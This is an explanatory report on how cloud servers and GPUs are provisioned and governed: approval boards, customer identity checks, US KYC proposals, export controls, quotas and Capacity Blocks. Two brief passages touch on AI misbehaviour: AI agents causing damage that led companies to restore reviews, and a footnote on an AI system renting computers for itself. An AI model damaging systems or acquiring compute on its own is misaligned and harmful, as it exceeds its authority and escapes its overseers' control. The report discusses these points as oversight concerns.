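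As RedMonk noted, the launch count includes only new instances, not those already running. A machine that runs for a year counts once, while a company that tests each code change on a new machine may add hundreds of launches in a day. A single request can start many machines, so there are fewer requests than launches. AWS also runs many of its other services on EC2 capacity, including Lambda, which runs short programs for customers who never ask for a server. AWS hasn't said how many of the 130 million launches come from such services.

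### The evidence on approval boards

Speed and convenience would be poor reasons to drop human approval if it prevented a lot of damage. The best-known evidence on whether it does comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which studied approval of changes to software and live systems. DevOps is an approach in which the people who write software also share responsibility for running it. Editing an infrastructure template is such a change, but launching one more machine from an existing template usually isn't, so DORA's findings apply to approval of each machine only by analogy.

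In the 2019 survey, almost 1,000 people answered questions about the main application they worked on. DORA measured how often the team released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly the team recovered from a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure that needed fixing. It then used a statistical method called cluster analysis to sort the answers into four groups. The "elite" group typically released several times a day, and 0 to 15% of its changes failed. The low performers released between once a month and once every six months, and 46 to 60% of their changes failed.

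DORA then looked at heavyweight approval processes, which require an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes. The outside body is often a change advisory board, a committee that meets to review proposed changes. People whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA also looked for a link between formal approval and lower failure rates and found no evidence of one.

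The other style is a clear process, in which team members know the steps for getting a change approved and are confident of getting through them in reasonable time. People with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. A company can have both styles at once if everybody understands its heavyweight process. In *Streamlining change approval*, their current guidance, DORA's researchers say that explaining the existing process more clearly improves performance even if the company keeps it, so a bank that can't abolish its board could start by explaining how approval works.

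According to DORA, a board might fail to reduce failures because waiting for approval makes each release bigger. If a board meets every two weeks, a team that finishes one change a day will have ten ready by the meeting and may release them together. When something then breaks, the engineers have ten changes to check instead of one. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation, in which more approvals lead to slower and larger releases, which lead to more failures.

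*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by members of the same research programme, reported similar results. It found that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, and "had no correlation with change fail rate", as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*. In another line quoted there, the book says such approval is worse than having no approval process at all, but the correlations are not enough to support that claim.

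The main limit of all this work is that it relies on correlations. DORA's model uses answers that people gave at one time, so it can't easily separate cause from effect. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so some of the low performers may have had an approval board because their changes kept failing. DORA also found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and it blamed both heavy processes and systems whose parts depend too closely on one another. Large companies tend to have both, so it's hard to say how much of the harm comes from the board.

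DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on (snowball sampling). It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with DevOps, whose members may well dislike committees. Respondents also reported their own results. Low performers made up 12% of the sample, or at most about 120 people, and the link between approvals and performance met a looser standard of statistical significance than most other links in the model. DORA belongs to a company that sells cloud services, although nothing in its methods suggests that this shaped the result.

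It is fair to conclude that outside approval usually slows teams down, and none of these studies found the safety benefit it was supposed to provide. It is much less certain that removing an approval board makes a company safer.

### The case for a second signature

A regulated company may have to require approval, because many rules call for segregation of duties, under which somebody other than the author must approve a change so that no one controls a process from beginning to end. DORA gives the examples of the security standard for companies that handle payment cards and the risk framework that US federal agencies follow. European banks also have to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which shares the acronym DORA. Fleming notes in *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* that the act has applied since January 2025.

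The research group DORA says a teammate can be the second person who approves a change. If the version history records an authenticated approval by someone other than the author, the company has segregation of duties without a committee. This meets the wording of the rule as DORA describes it, but auditors may still want a more independent reviewer, because a teammate has the same manager and deadline as the author.

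Independence matters because segregation of duties exists partly to stop fraud. A dishonest engineer who adds a hidden way into a payment system may cause no outage, and the change would count as a success in all four of DORA's measures. The survey therefore can't show whether outside approval catches such changes. Its failure rate also doesn't account for severity. A page that loads slowly for ten minutes and a payment system that is down for a day each count as one failed change. A bank might reasonably accept months of delay to avoid a day-long payment outage, if it had good reason to think the board would prevent it.

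That condition weakens the case for boards, since DORA argues that people so far from a change may not understand its implications. Evidence from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority also weakens it. In a passage that sysdesign-wiki quotes, the regulator reported that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than firms with longer cycles. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* goes further, arguing that manual governance in banks adds to the risk because it depends on so much paperwork. Regulation doesn't seem to rule out speed, since DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) found high performers in highly regulated industries as well as in others.

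The value of a second person's approval depends on what they are approving. An independent reviewer could plausibly catch something a teammate missed in a change to the payment system, but would have almost nothing new to examine in one more machine from an approved template. A regulated firm can keep independent review for the system change, drop it for the machine, and still name for its auditor the person behind every decision that shaped the machine.

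### Where tickets survive

A ticket is a numbered request in a tracking system, which somebody has to approve or carry out. Tickets for servers hadn't disappeared by 2019. In DORA's survey, 72% of the elite group had automated how they provisioned test environments, compared with 39% of the low performers. Automated deployment to live systems was used by 69% of the elite group and 17% of the low performers. The sample leaned towards companies that already favoured automation, so the figures for business as a whole were probably lower.

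Some companies bought cloud services but still made engineers fill out the old request forms. An engineer who has to file a ticket and wait a week for someone in IT to create a machine gains little from the provider's self-service. DORA found that the highest performers were 24 times more likely than the low performers to have all five of NIST's essential characteristics of cloud computing, which include on-demand self-service.

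Other companies keep the ticket but have software fill it in. ServiceNow's *DevOps change acceleration* explains how to connect its widely used ticketing system to a pipeline. When the pipeline reaches a controlled step, the system automatically opens a change request. If a company has assigned reviewers, the system sends them the request for approval. The company can also write policies that approve requests automatically under certain conditions. One program then files the ticket and another approves it, and people see it only if they look for it. The auditor still gets a numbered record, but whoever wrote the policy effectively gave the approval.

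Cloud providers encourage automated approval. In *Design adaptive approval workflows without compromising safety*, AWS tells customers to support it with data from their version control and release tools, and to avoid "complex, human-driven collaboration between teams". DORA would keep approval boards but have them coordinate teams, improve the process and settle questions such as whether to launch early at a higher risk. Automatic analysis would pick out the riskiest changes for closer attention. Companies tend to keep human approval longest for risky requests, such as opening a system to the internet, changing a live payment system or renting unusually expensive machines. Some companies have also brought reviews back after AI agents caused damage.

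Engineers still have to wait when machines run short, whether or not they need a ticket. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*, which cites The Information, AWS told its own engineers in May 2026 to waste less processing power so that paying customers would have enough. Those engineers used to get an instance within hours, but by August some were waiting days.

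## What does a provider check before it opens an account?

A new customer can open a cloud account in a few minutes. In 2006, Sun's customers waited 24 hours while it checked them against US export controls, but today's big providers are usually much quicker. Nobody at the provider will look at the machines afterwards, so sign-up is its best chance to turn somebody away. Once the account is open, the provider has good reason to expect payment but only a rough idea of the customer's identity.

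### What AWS, Google and Microsoft ask for

AWS is introducing a new sign-up process, so far to a limited number of customers. As AWS describes it, the customer logs in with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login, gives a name, types in a code that arrives by email, chooses a password and enters contact details. AWS then creates the account. It may also ask for a payment card, in which case it holds $1 on the card for three to five days "to verify your account and prevent fraud". A customer on the free plan can't run up charges until they upgrade to a paid one. The customer doesn't have to show a passport or wait for a member of staff at any point in the process.

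The older AWS process also sends a code to the customer's phone. Customers sign up for Google Cloud with a Google account, and Google asks for a payment method even for the free trial. Customers sign up for Azure with a Microsoft account, and Microsoft asks for a phone number and a card. All three companies make the customer accept their terms, and the details vary by country.

Cloud providers make similar checks before opening an account, more out of habit and commercial sense than because of law. The US Commerce Department asked providers in 2021 what they collected, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises the replies. Providers normally required an email address and a means of payment, though they did not all collect the same data.

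| Check | What the provider learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Email code | The customer can read mail at that address | Who the customer is |
| Phone code | The customer can receive messages at that number | Who owns the phone |
| Card and $1 hold | The card works | Whether the cardholder agreed, or could pay a large bill |
| Contact details | What the customer typed | Whether it is true |
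| Acceptance of terms | The provider may close the account for a breach | What the customer intends |

Software normally does all of these checks. Providers also use fraud-detection software to look for sign-ups that resemble earlier frauds, and they keep the details secret so that fraudsters can't use them to avoid detection. US companies may not deal with people under US sanctions, so providers must also screen names and countries, although someone can get past the name check by giving a false name.

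The provider probably learns most from the payment card, because a bank has usually identified the cardholder already. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify their customers' identities. The cloud provider never sees the bank's file, but investigators with the right court order can use the card number to find it.

Low quotas partly make up for what the provider doesn't know about a new customer. A new account that can run only a few small machines, and none with AI chips, can't cost Amazon much before the first bill is due.

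Very large customers usually don't sign up through self-service. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally involves negotiation with a sales team. They suspect that providers already do something like a KYC check on such customers to ensure payment.

### Smaller GPU rental firms

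Dozens of smaller firms rent out GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Some sign long contracts for thousands of chips and know their customers about as well as Amazon knows its largest ones. Others rent single machines by the hour to anyone with an email address and some credit. RunPod and Vast.ai both let customers pay in advance and have accepted cryptocurrency as well as cards. Vast.ai is a marketplace, so the machine may belong to a third party who never deals with the customer directly.

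Taking payment in advance removes a provider's main commercial reason to check customers, which is the risk of not being paid. Amazon bills customers after they use its machines, so it loses money if the card is stolen. A provider that has already been paid can stop the machine when the credit runs out. Cryptocurrency reduces the risk further because no bank can reverse the payment months later. It may also leave the provider without the bank's information about the payer, although some providers take cryptocurrency through a payment company that does its own identity checks.

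So a provider can be safe from fraud while knowing almost nothing about its customers. Whether that matters depends on what one thinks the checks are for.

### What gets past the checks

Ordinary sign-up checks are reasonably good at stopping the cruder kinds of card fraud and people who open accounts in bulk to collect free credit. They are much worse at identifying customers who mean harm. Someone with a genuine card and phone can pass every check, attack a hospital the next day, and lose only the account.

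The checks apply only to the customer who signs up. They don't cover someone who steals a working key from an existing customer. They also don't cover a company's employees, contractors and scripts, or an AI agent it has given credentials to. A company that creates hundreds of accounts through Amazon's API goes through the full process only once, for the account that pays.

Commerce also worried that attackers who lose one rented server can quickly rent another, which makes them hard to follow. Its other concern was that they can rent from a foreign reseller, which buys capacity from an American provider and sells it on, perhaps without recording who bought it.

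It is unclear how often this happens. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include cloud and web hosting companies, complained that three years of government work on the problem had produced no reliable data on which services attackers abuse or how much harm results. The coalition was arguing against regulation, but the complaint seems fair.

### Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposed rule

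On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and keep records of them. Under its other main power, which the order calls "special measures", Commerce could bar a particular foreigner from holding an account or restrict accounts from a whole country. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021), in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, compare this power to one the Treasury uses against foreign banks it suspects of money laundering.

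Commerce took three years to publish a proposed rule, which appeared on 29 January 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Each provider would need a written "customer identification program", which would work roughly like this:

1. The provider finds out whether the customer, and anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it, is a US person. That term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anybody located in the United States.
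2. If all of them are, the rule doesn't apply to the account.
3. If any of them is foreign, the provider collects names, addresses, phone and email details, the means and source of payment (including any cryptocurrency wallet), and the places from which the customer will use the service.
4. The provider verifies the identity before opening the account, using documents, other evidence or both.
5. It keeps the file for at least two years after the account closes or somebody last uses it.

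The provider would also record the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. Its program would have to include rules for when to refuse an account, allow restricted use in the meantime, or close the account if the provider couldn't verify the customer's identity. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks. A provider could apply for an exemption if it could show Commerce that it had a good enough system for deterring abuse.

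Under the rule, a verified customer could still start servers without anyone approving each one, and the provider's software could do much of the verifying. The rule would make a difference later, when investigators traced an attack to a rented server and asked the provider who had rented it. One of its stated purposes was to make such requests easier to answer.

### Reporting large AI training runs

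The proposed rule also drew on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, which told Commerce to make cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have to report when they had "knowledge" of such training. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that it was happening, which an investigator could infer from wilful blindness.

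The coalition objected that providers don't watch what customers run and couldn't recognise such a model if they did. Egan and Heim had already suggested a way round this. A provider has to count chip-hours in order to send a bill, and chip-hours convert into an upper limit on computation:

```
operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip
```

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second of the kind used in AI training, so a customer with 10,000 of them could do up to 8.6 × 10^23 a day. At that rate, the customer would reach 10^26 operations, the interim threshold in Executive Order 14110, on day 116. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50% and 80% of whatever threshold applies, which would be days 58 and 93 here. The provider doesn't need to look at any code or data, but it has to either complete its identity checks before the customer reaches the threshold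 or cut off access.

The count is crude because real chips run well below their top speed, and developers spend a good deal of computation on experiments that never become part of the final model. A provider also can't easily tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Egan and Heim accept these limitations because they expect few customers to be near the threshold, with most using far less computation and a few using far more.

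Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at the level of computing used for GPT-4, which by their figure cost about $50 million to train. Above that level, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, the identity of every significant owner, and a general description of what the computing was for. It would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. They imagined that the 2021 order might provide a much lighter check for everyone below that level.

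Egan and Heim based their proposal on banking regulation and also drew warnings from it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could likewise split a training run between several providers, or between several companies that it secretly owned. Egan and Heim would let providers share information, with legal protection if competition law would otherwise prevent it. They also note that banks largely ignored the reporting rules until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. The computing threshold would also go out of date, since better algorithms need less computation for the same result.

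I find their best argument to be about chips abroad, so it deserves stating plainly.

Once the United States lets a chip leave the country, it can't get the chip back or control how it is used. A provider that rents out the chip can see how much the customer uses and can cut off access at any time. On this view, renting to foreign customers is safer than selling to them, provided the provider knows who the customer is. A footnote adds that checks on legal identity should also stop an AI system from renting computers for itself.

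### The providers' objections

In its comments on the 2024 rule, the coalition argued that a provider would in practice have to check everyone, because it can't exempt US persons until it knows who they are. The rule's text supports this, since it called for "reasonable due diligence" on anyone claiming to be a US person. The coalition also feared that the definition of a cloud service was loose enough to include blogging sites and private browsing services.

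The coalition disputed Commerce's estimate, which it said was 20 minutes and $39 per check. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. A provider with 1,000 new accounts to check each year, the top of Commerce's range, would spend $39,000 by Commerce's estimate and at least $500,000 at the banks' reported costs.

The bank figures should be discounted somewhat, because they come from Fenergo, which sells software for these checks, and because working out who owns a multinational takes far longer than comparing a passport with a photograph. Commerce's estimate looks plausible for an individual but much too low for a company with several layers of owners. The cost of setting up the system may matter more. One coalition member thought a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million before it could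 check any customers.

The privacy objection is partly that identity records could leak, since every small hosting company would store them. Commerce's answer was to require encryption or similar protection and to limit who could see the files. These safeguards don't help a dissident who can't safely give a name to anyone, and the coalition was right to raise that case.

Providers also expected to lose customers to foreign rivals that asked fewer questions. This objection is strong for ordinary servers, which companies in dozens of countries rent out for a few dollars a month. It is weaker for the clusters that Egan and Heim had in mind, because few companies have enough advanced chips and American companies own much of the world's data-centre capacity. Egan and Heim still concede that checks required only by the United States would eventually push some customers elsewhere, and they want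 allied governments to adopt the same checks.

The coalition also raises the problem of evasion. It quotes a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse and expected a bigger market in stolen and borrowed identities. The committee's members are mostly industry executives, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but they are right on the narrower point that a determined attacker will find someone else's identity documents to use.

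A front company can fool a seller too, or give it an excuse. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence, which makes software for designing chips. According to the US government, Cadence had reason to know that one of its customers was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, to which it couldn't legally sell without a licence. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. The customer got the software by using an alias, but prosecutors could still charge Cadence because it had a duty to know its customer.

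The best reply to the objection that people can evade identity checks is roughly that the checks still make abuse slower and more expensive, and leave a record that may contain a mistake by the abuser. Nobody has measured how much abuse they would prevent, and neither the Commerce Department nor the coalition offered a figure.

### China's real-name rules

China already requires identity checks of the kind that the United States only proposed. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires many internet companies to get a user's real identity before providing a service. A law against telecoms and online fraud, in force since December 2022, explicitly covers cloud services and server hosting. Customers of Alibaba Cloud, the country's largest provider, must complete real-name registration before renting a machine in mainland China. An individual typically uses an identity card and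 a face scan, and a company uses its business licence.

China has a very large cloud industry despite checking every customer's identity, so universal checks are clearly possible. The checks are also largely automatic, which keeps them cheap. But Chinese providers can compare a customer's details with a single national identity system, and the United States has no national identity card.

The 2022 law also bans people from illegally selling, renting out or lending their phone cards, bank accounts and internet accounts, which suggests that people were still evading the checks. China's rules also support the privacy objection, because the police can use them to find the owner of a website critical of the government as well as a fraudster.

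### What became of the American rule

The 2024 rule never took effect. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting AI training runs and for the order's demands on foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finish the rule's requirements for identifying foreign customers, but it has shown little sign of planning to.

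Most likely, the cloud rule is dormant and ordinary customers sign up much as they did before anyone proposed it. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones as the responsible bureau's three main projects for the 2026 fiscal year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's wider agenda, doesn't list the rule as planned, completed or withdrawn. That omission isn't conclusive, because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade.

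### Remote access to AI chips

Customers who want a great many AI chips now face different rules, which come from export controls. For years, these controls covered selling chips but not renting them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Commerce Department took the position in 2009 that the export regulations didn't cover providing computing power through a grid or cloud, and confirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one in another country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was selling this kind of access.

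The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies from restricted countries. A company falls into this group if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

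Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 of the eight-chip machines that Amazon rents out. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading chips across several buildings.

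This is much lower than the threshold for training runs in Biden's order. At full speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule also depends on where a customer's parent company is based, whereas Egan and Heim would have checked any customer with a large enough order and restricted only those on a government list. But it shares their central idea of leaving small customers alone and investigating the owners of large ones.

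The rule applies to chips that go to overseas data centres, or change use there. It doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let Commerce control remote access as it now controls exports. The bill had evidently not become law by late June, when two congressmen still described rented chips as a loophole. Commerce seems to have still been working without it when it wrote the November rule, which relies on the movement of hardware.

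Those two congressmen, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, were introducing a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would allow providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

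## Which requests still reach a person at the provider?

Nobody at Amazon, Google or Microsoft normally looks at a request for one ordinary server. A request for a hundred servers with AI chips is more likely to reach a person, either because it exceeds the customer's quota or because the provider is short of chips and its staff have to choose who gets them. Staff may also step in after the machines have started, for instance if the customer stops paying or somebody reports an attack coming from them.

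### Starting quotas

A new AWS account can typically run a few small machines and no GPUs, and AWS warns that new or little-used accounts may start with quotas below the published defaults. The p5.48xlarge, a machine with eight H100 chips, has 192 vCPUs, so a customer needs a quota of 192 vCPUs for that machine family to start one on demand, and 19,200 to start a hundred.

Google Cloud counts GPUs instead of vCPUs. It sets one limit for each GPU model in each region and another for a customer's total GPUs across all regions, and the customer has to request increases to both.

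Quotas can also rise without a request. AWS raises them for on-demand machines as a customer's use grows, and Google Cloud has an optional "quota adjuster" that typically adds 10 to 20% when use nears the limit. Neither helps a customer whose GPU quota is zero, because there is no use to measure and a percentage increase would leave the quota at zero.

In November 2025 AWS added a similar option that covers many of its services (AWS 2025). According to the China-region edition of AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, the software requests a quota increase without opening a support case. If the request is denied, the customer isn't told why. The customer can then apply manually, and a support engineer may approve a request that the automatic process rejected.

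Some customers write their own software to request quota increases. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* tells them to test it carefully because of the risk of "a growth feedback loop". If a bug made autoscaling keep adding machines, the customer's software could keep requesting higher quotas and the provider's could keep approving them until the autoscaling group reached its maximum size.

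### Larger increases

AWS's *Requesting a quota increase* says that software usually approves smaller increases, while larger ones go to support staff, who can approve, refuse or partly grant them. AWS doesn't say how large an increase must be to go to staff. An increase may take a couple of days to arrive, and AWS doesn't prioritize quota requests.

The form has a box for the use case. AWS advises customers who want to try several types of GPU machine to list the types there and say whether they will all run at once. So the provider now asks what the servers are for, much as a company's own managers used to. It has less information to judge the answer because it doesn't know the customer's business, and it mostly cares whether it has the machines and will get paid.

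Google relies more on software. It says automated systems evaluate most requests for more quota, using criteria that include available capacity and how long the customer has been with Google. It keeps the full criteria secret so that people can't game them. Some requests go on to human reviewers, who also follow criteria but can consider a customer's particular circumstances. Google may ask for payment in advance, which then counts towards future charges. Customers can also have a program request more quota. Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* includes an example that does this whenever use passes 80% of the quota. A justification is optional.

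Microsoft usually answers a request for more quota within a few minutes. If it refuses, it offers a link for opening a support request, which goes to an engineer. SkyPilot is a tool for running AI jobs on several clouds, and its guide *Requesting Quota Increase* says that most GPU machines on Azure still need a support request, so customers who want GPUs may as well start with one. The guide also advises customers to answer any emails asking how they will use the machines.

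This process can go badly for small customers. In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant*, a researcher with a quota of one GPU describes asking for a second and getting an immediate automated denial every time. Support staff said they couldn't override it and sent the researcher to the sales team, which hadn't replied. The researcher guessed that paying with a grant instead of a credit card had set off a fraud check. In *Quota*, another user, Bigmojr8106, found instructions on Google's form to contact sales for even a single L4, one of Google's smaller GPUs. The reply on the forum was that eligibility depends on past use and that sales would be in touch within two to three business days.

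An answer in the Microsoft forum thread *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* recommends requesting an increase one to three months before the machines are needed. It adds that customers with an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's contract for large organisations, probably have a better chance. People go to forums when something has gone wrong, so these cases don't show how often requests fail. They do show that a person can be hard to reach even after a request is escalated, and that the person may work in sales.

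### The shortage of GPUs in 2026

A customer with a big enough quota may still find no free GPUs. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (November 2026) reported remarks by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through the end of 2027 and allocated part of 2028, but was still holding some machines back for on-demand customers. Engineers who discussed the remarks said they were having trouble getting even ordinary EC2 machines on demand, and that other providers were short too.

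Smaller providers seem to have been in much the same position a few weeks earlier. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a survey of firms that rent out GPUs, said that "GPU supply has gone to zero." That is surely an exaggeration, but prices did rise. AWS charged $34.61 an hour to reserve a machine with eight H200 chips before it raised its reservation prices by about 15%, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported a second rise of about 20% in July, which took the price to $47.76. Together the two rises come to 38%, which was unusual because computing had been getting cheaper for most of EC2's history.

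However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups rented too many and are quietly trying to pass them on. This surplus is compatible with a shortage at AWS. Customers who feared a shortage may have signed for more than they needed, leaving AWS with little to sell and the start-ups with machines to spare. If the surplus lasts, a newcomer may find it easier to get GPUs, though anyone who gets them through a broker will again be dealing with a person.

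Google has gone furthest in removing its best chips from on-demand rental. It has no standard quota for H200, B200, GB200 or GB300 chips, so customers cannot ask for a higher one. Google Cloud's *Capacity overview* says on-demand rental is limited to what it calls general GPUs, which are mostly older or smaller. Customers can still get most of the powerful chips without talking to anybody, but on worse terms. "Spot" machines are cheap, but Google can take them back at any time. "Flex-start" requests wait until machines are free, and the machines then run for at most seven days.

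### Multi-year contracts

Large requests for scarce machines still reach a person, because somebody has to decide who gets the machines and when. For small requests, EC2's software can refuse a launch when no machines are free and give the next one to whoever asks first once it becomes available. But a company that wants thousands of interconnected GPUs for two years can't get them by retrying every few minutes, and the provider may not have bought them yet.

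A salesperson and the customer therefore negotiate the number and type of chips, the delivery date, the length of the contract and the price, and usually what happens if the hardware arrives late or breaks. Many such contracts are "take or pay", meaning the customer pays for the machines whether or not it uses them. In *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*, Stevens (2026) reports a claim by Aran Khanna of Archera that AI is pushing companies into commitments of several years to get GPUs at all. Archera has an interest in the matter because it sells protection against such commitments going wrong, but the claim fits with AWS having sold most of its large capacity more than a year ahead.

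The credit check matters most here. A hundred machines with eight H100s each, at AWS's mid-2026 reservation price of $41.53 per machine per hour, would cost about $109 million over three years. A long contract would normally bring a lower hourly rate, but the provider still has to buy the hardware at the start and recover the money over years. If a start-up customer goes bankrupt in the second year, the provider is left with ageing chips. Its finance staff will therefore want to see the customer's accounts, and may ask for a deposit or a guarantee from a richer company. They are checking whether the customer can pay, and consider what it plans to do with the machines only incidentally.

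Senior executives and lawyers work for months on the largest agreements, which are made public. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years. Both companies' boards probably hear about a deal of that size.

Google lets software handle some bookings but requires staff for others. For a large reservation of more than 90 days, the customer must contact Google's account team, which arranges the capacity and raises the quota to match. Google Cloud's *About accelerator consumption options for AI/ML workloads in GKE* requires the involvement of a "Technical Account Manager", an adviser assigned to the customer. Some reservations need only a written request, but Google still reviews it, and Google Cloud's *Choose a reservation type* gives five business days for an answer.

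### Booking a cluster by API

The providers have also moved some large requests the other way, from sales staff to software. AWS began selling Capacity Blocks in 2023. A Capacity Block is a reservation of GPU machines for a fixed period, which the customer books much as one books a hotel room:

1. The customer chooses a type of machine, how many, for how many days, and a range of dates.
2. AWS's software returns the cheapest offer that fits.
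3. The customer pays the whole reservation fee immediately and can't cancel.
4. When the period begins, the customer launches machines with RunInstances, naming the reservation.
5. On the last day, AWS starts shutting the machines down at 11:00 UTC, half an hour before the block ends.

Customers can automate their part in all of this through API calls. AWS at first sold blocks of up to 64 machines for 1 to 14 days. A year later, it allowed blocks to last six months and begin within minutes (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024). *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* now lists a maximum length of 182 days. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead or, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, find offers that start in as little as 30 minutes. An organisation can have up to 256 machines in blocks on any one date, across all its accounts.

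Machines booked through AWS's Capacity Blocks don't count towards the on-demand quota. A customer with a GPU quota of zero can therefore book a p5.48xlarge without getting support staff to raise it, if AWS has one available. At the July prices in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, that machine costs just under $1,000 a day in most US regions. A full block of 64 machines for 182 days costs $11.6 million.

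Payment up front replaces much of the review that staff would otherwise do. AWS doesn't have to worry about an unpaid bill, and a customer who has paid for 64 machines is unlikely to have reserved them without a reason. AWS also revises the price according to supply and demand, so staff don't have to decide who gets scarce chips. Most newcomers couldn't put $11.6 million on a credit card, and a company that has arranged to pay by invoice has probably already passed a credit check. Customers with a large balance and no track record are rarer, but they can book machines much more easily through this system than through a sales team.

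Google's equivalent is "calendar mode". According to Google Cloud, a customer can search for available dates and reserve up to 80 machines for up to 90 days without using any quota. With eight GPUs in each machine, that is a maximum of 640 GPUs.

AWS's self-service limit of 256 machines gives a customer 2,048 H100 chips. Training AI at full speed for 182 days, these would perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, a third of the 10^26 at which Biden's revoked order would have required a report. Real training runs get well below full speed, but B200 chips, which AWS also sells in blocks, are more than twice as fast. Self-service is therefore now enough for a good deal of serious AI development, though a company that wants 100,000 chips at once needs almost 50 times what AWS allows.

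Depending on the customer's nationality, a request may need a government's approval as well as the provider's. For example, if a Chinese company wanted a hundred eight-GPU H100 machines in an overseas data centre, someone might first have to apply for an export licence. Those machines would contain 800 H100s, and the US rules of November 2026 begin to apply at about 760.

### Suspending an account

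Every provider also has staff who deal with fraud and abuse after machines are running. AWS calls its group Trust & Safety. Their work starts with some sign of trouble, and the commonest signs come from outside the account:

- A victim complains that a rented machine is sending spam, hosting a fake bank page or attacking a website.
- The provider's own software notices unusual traffic, or a new account that suddenly uses everything its quota allows.
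- A bank reports that the payment card was stolen, or a bill goes unpaid.
- The police or a court send an order.

How fast providers respond depends on the sign of abuse. Software can block a suspicious new account within minutes, before a person has looked at it. When someone complains about an established customer, AWS usually forwards the details to the customer and asks for an explanation within 24 hours. It may suspend the account if it hears nothing, or sooner if the harm is serious. A hacked company that sees the message in time can fix the problem without losing its website, but an attacker also gets up to a day, which is enough to do a good deal of damage with a rented machine. The big providers don't publish how long cases take from complaint to suspension, so it's unclear how typical the 24 hours are.

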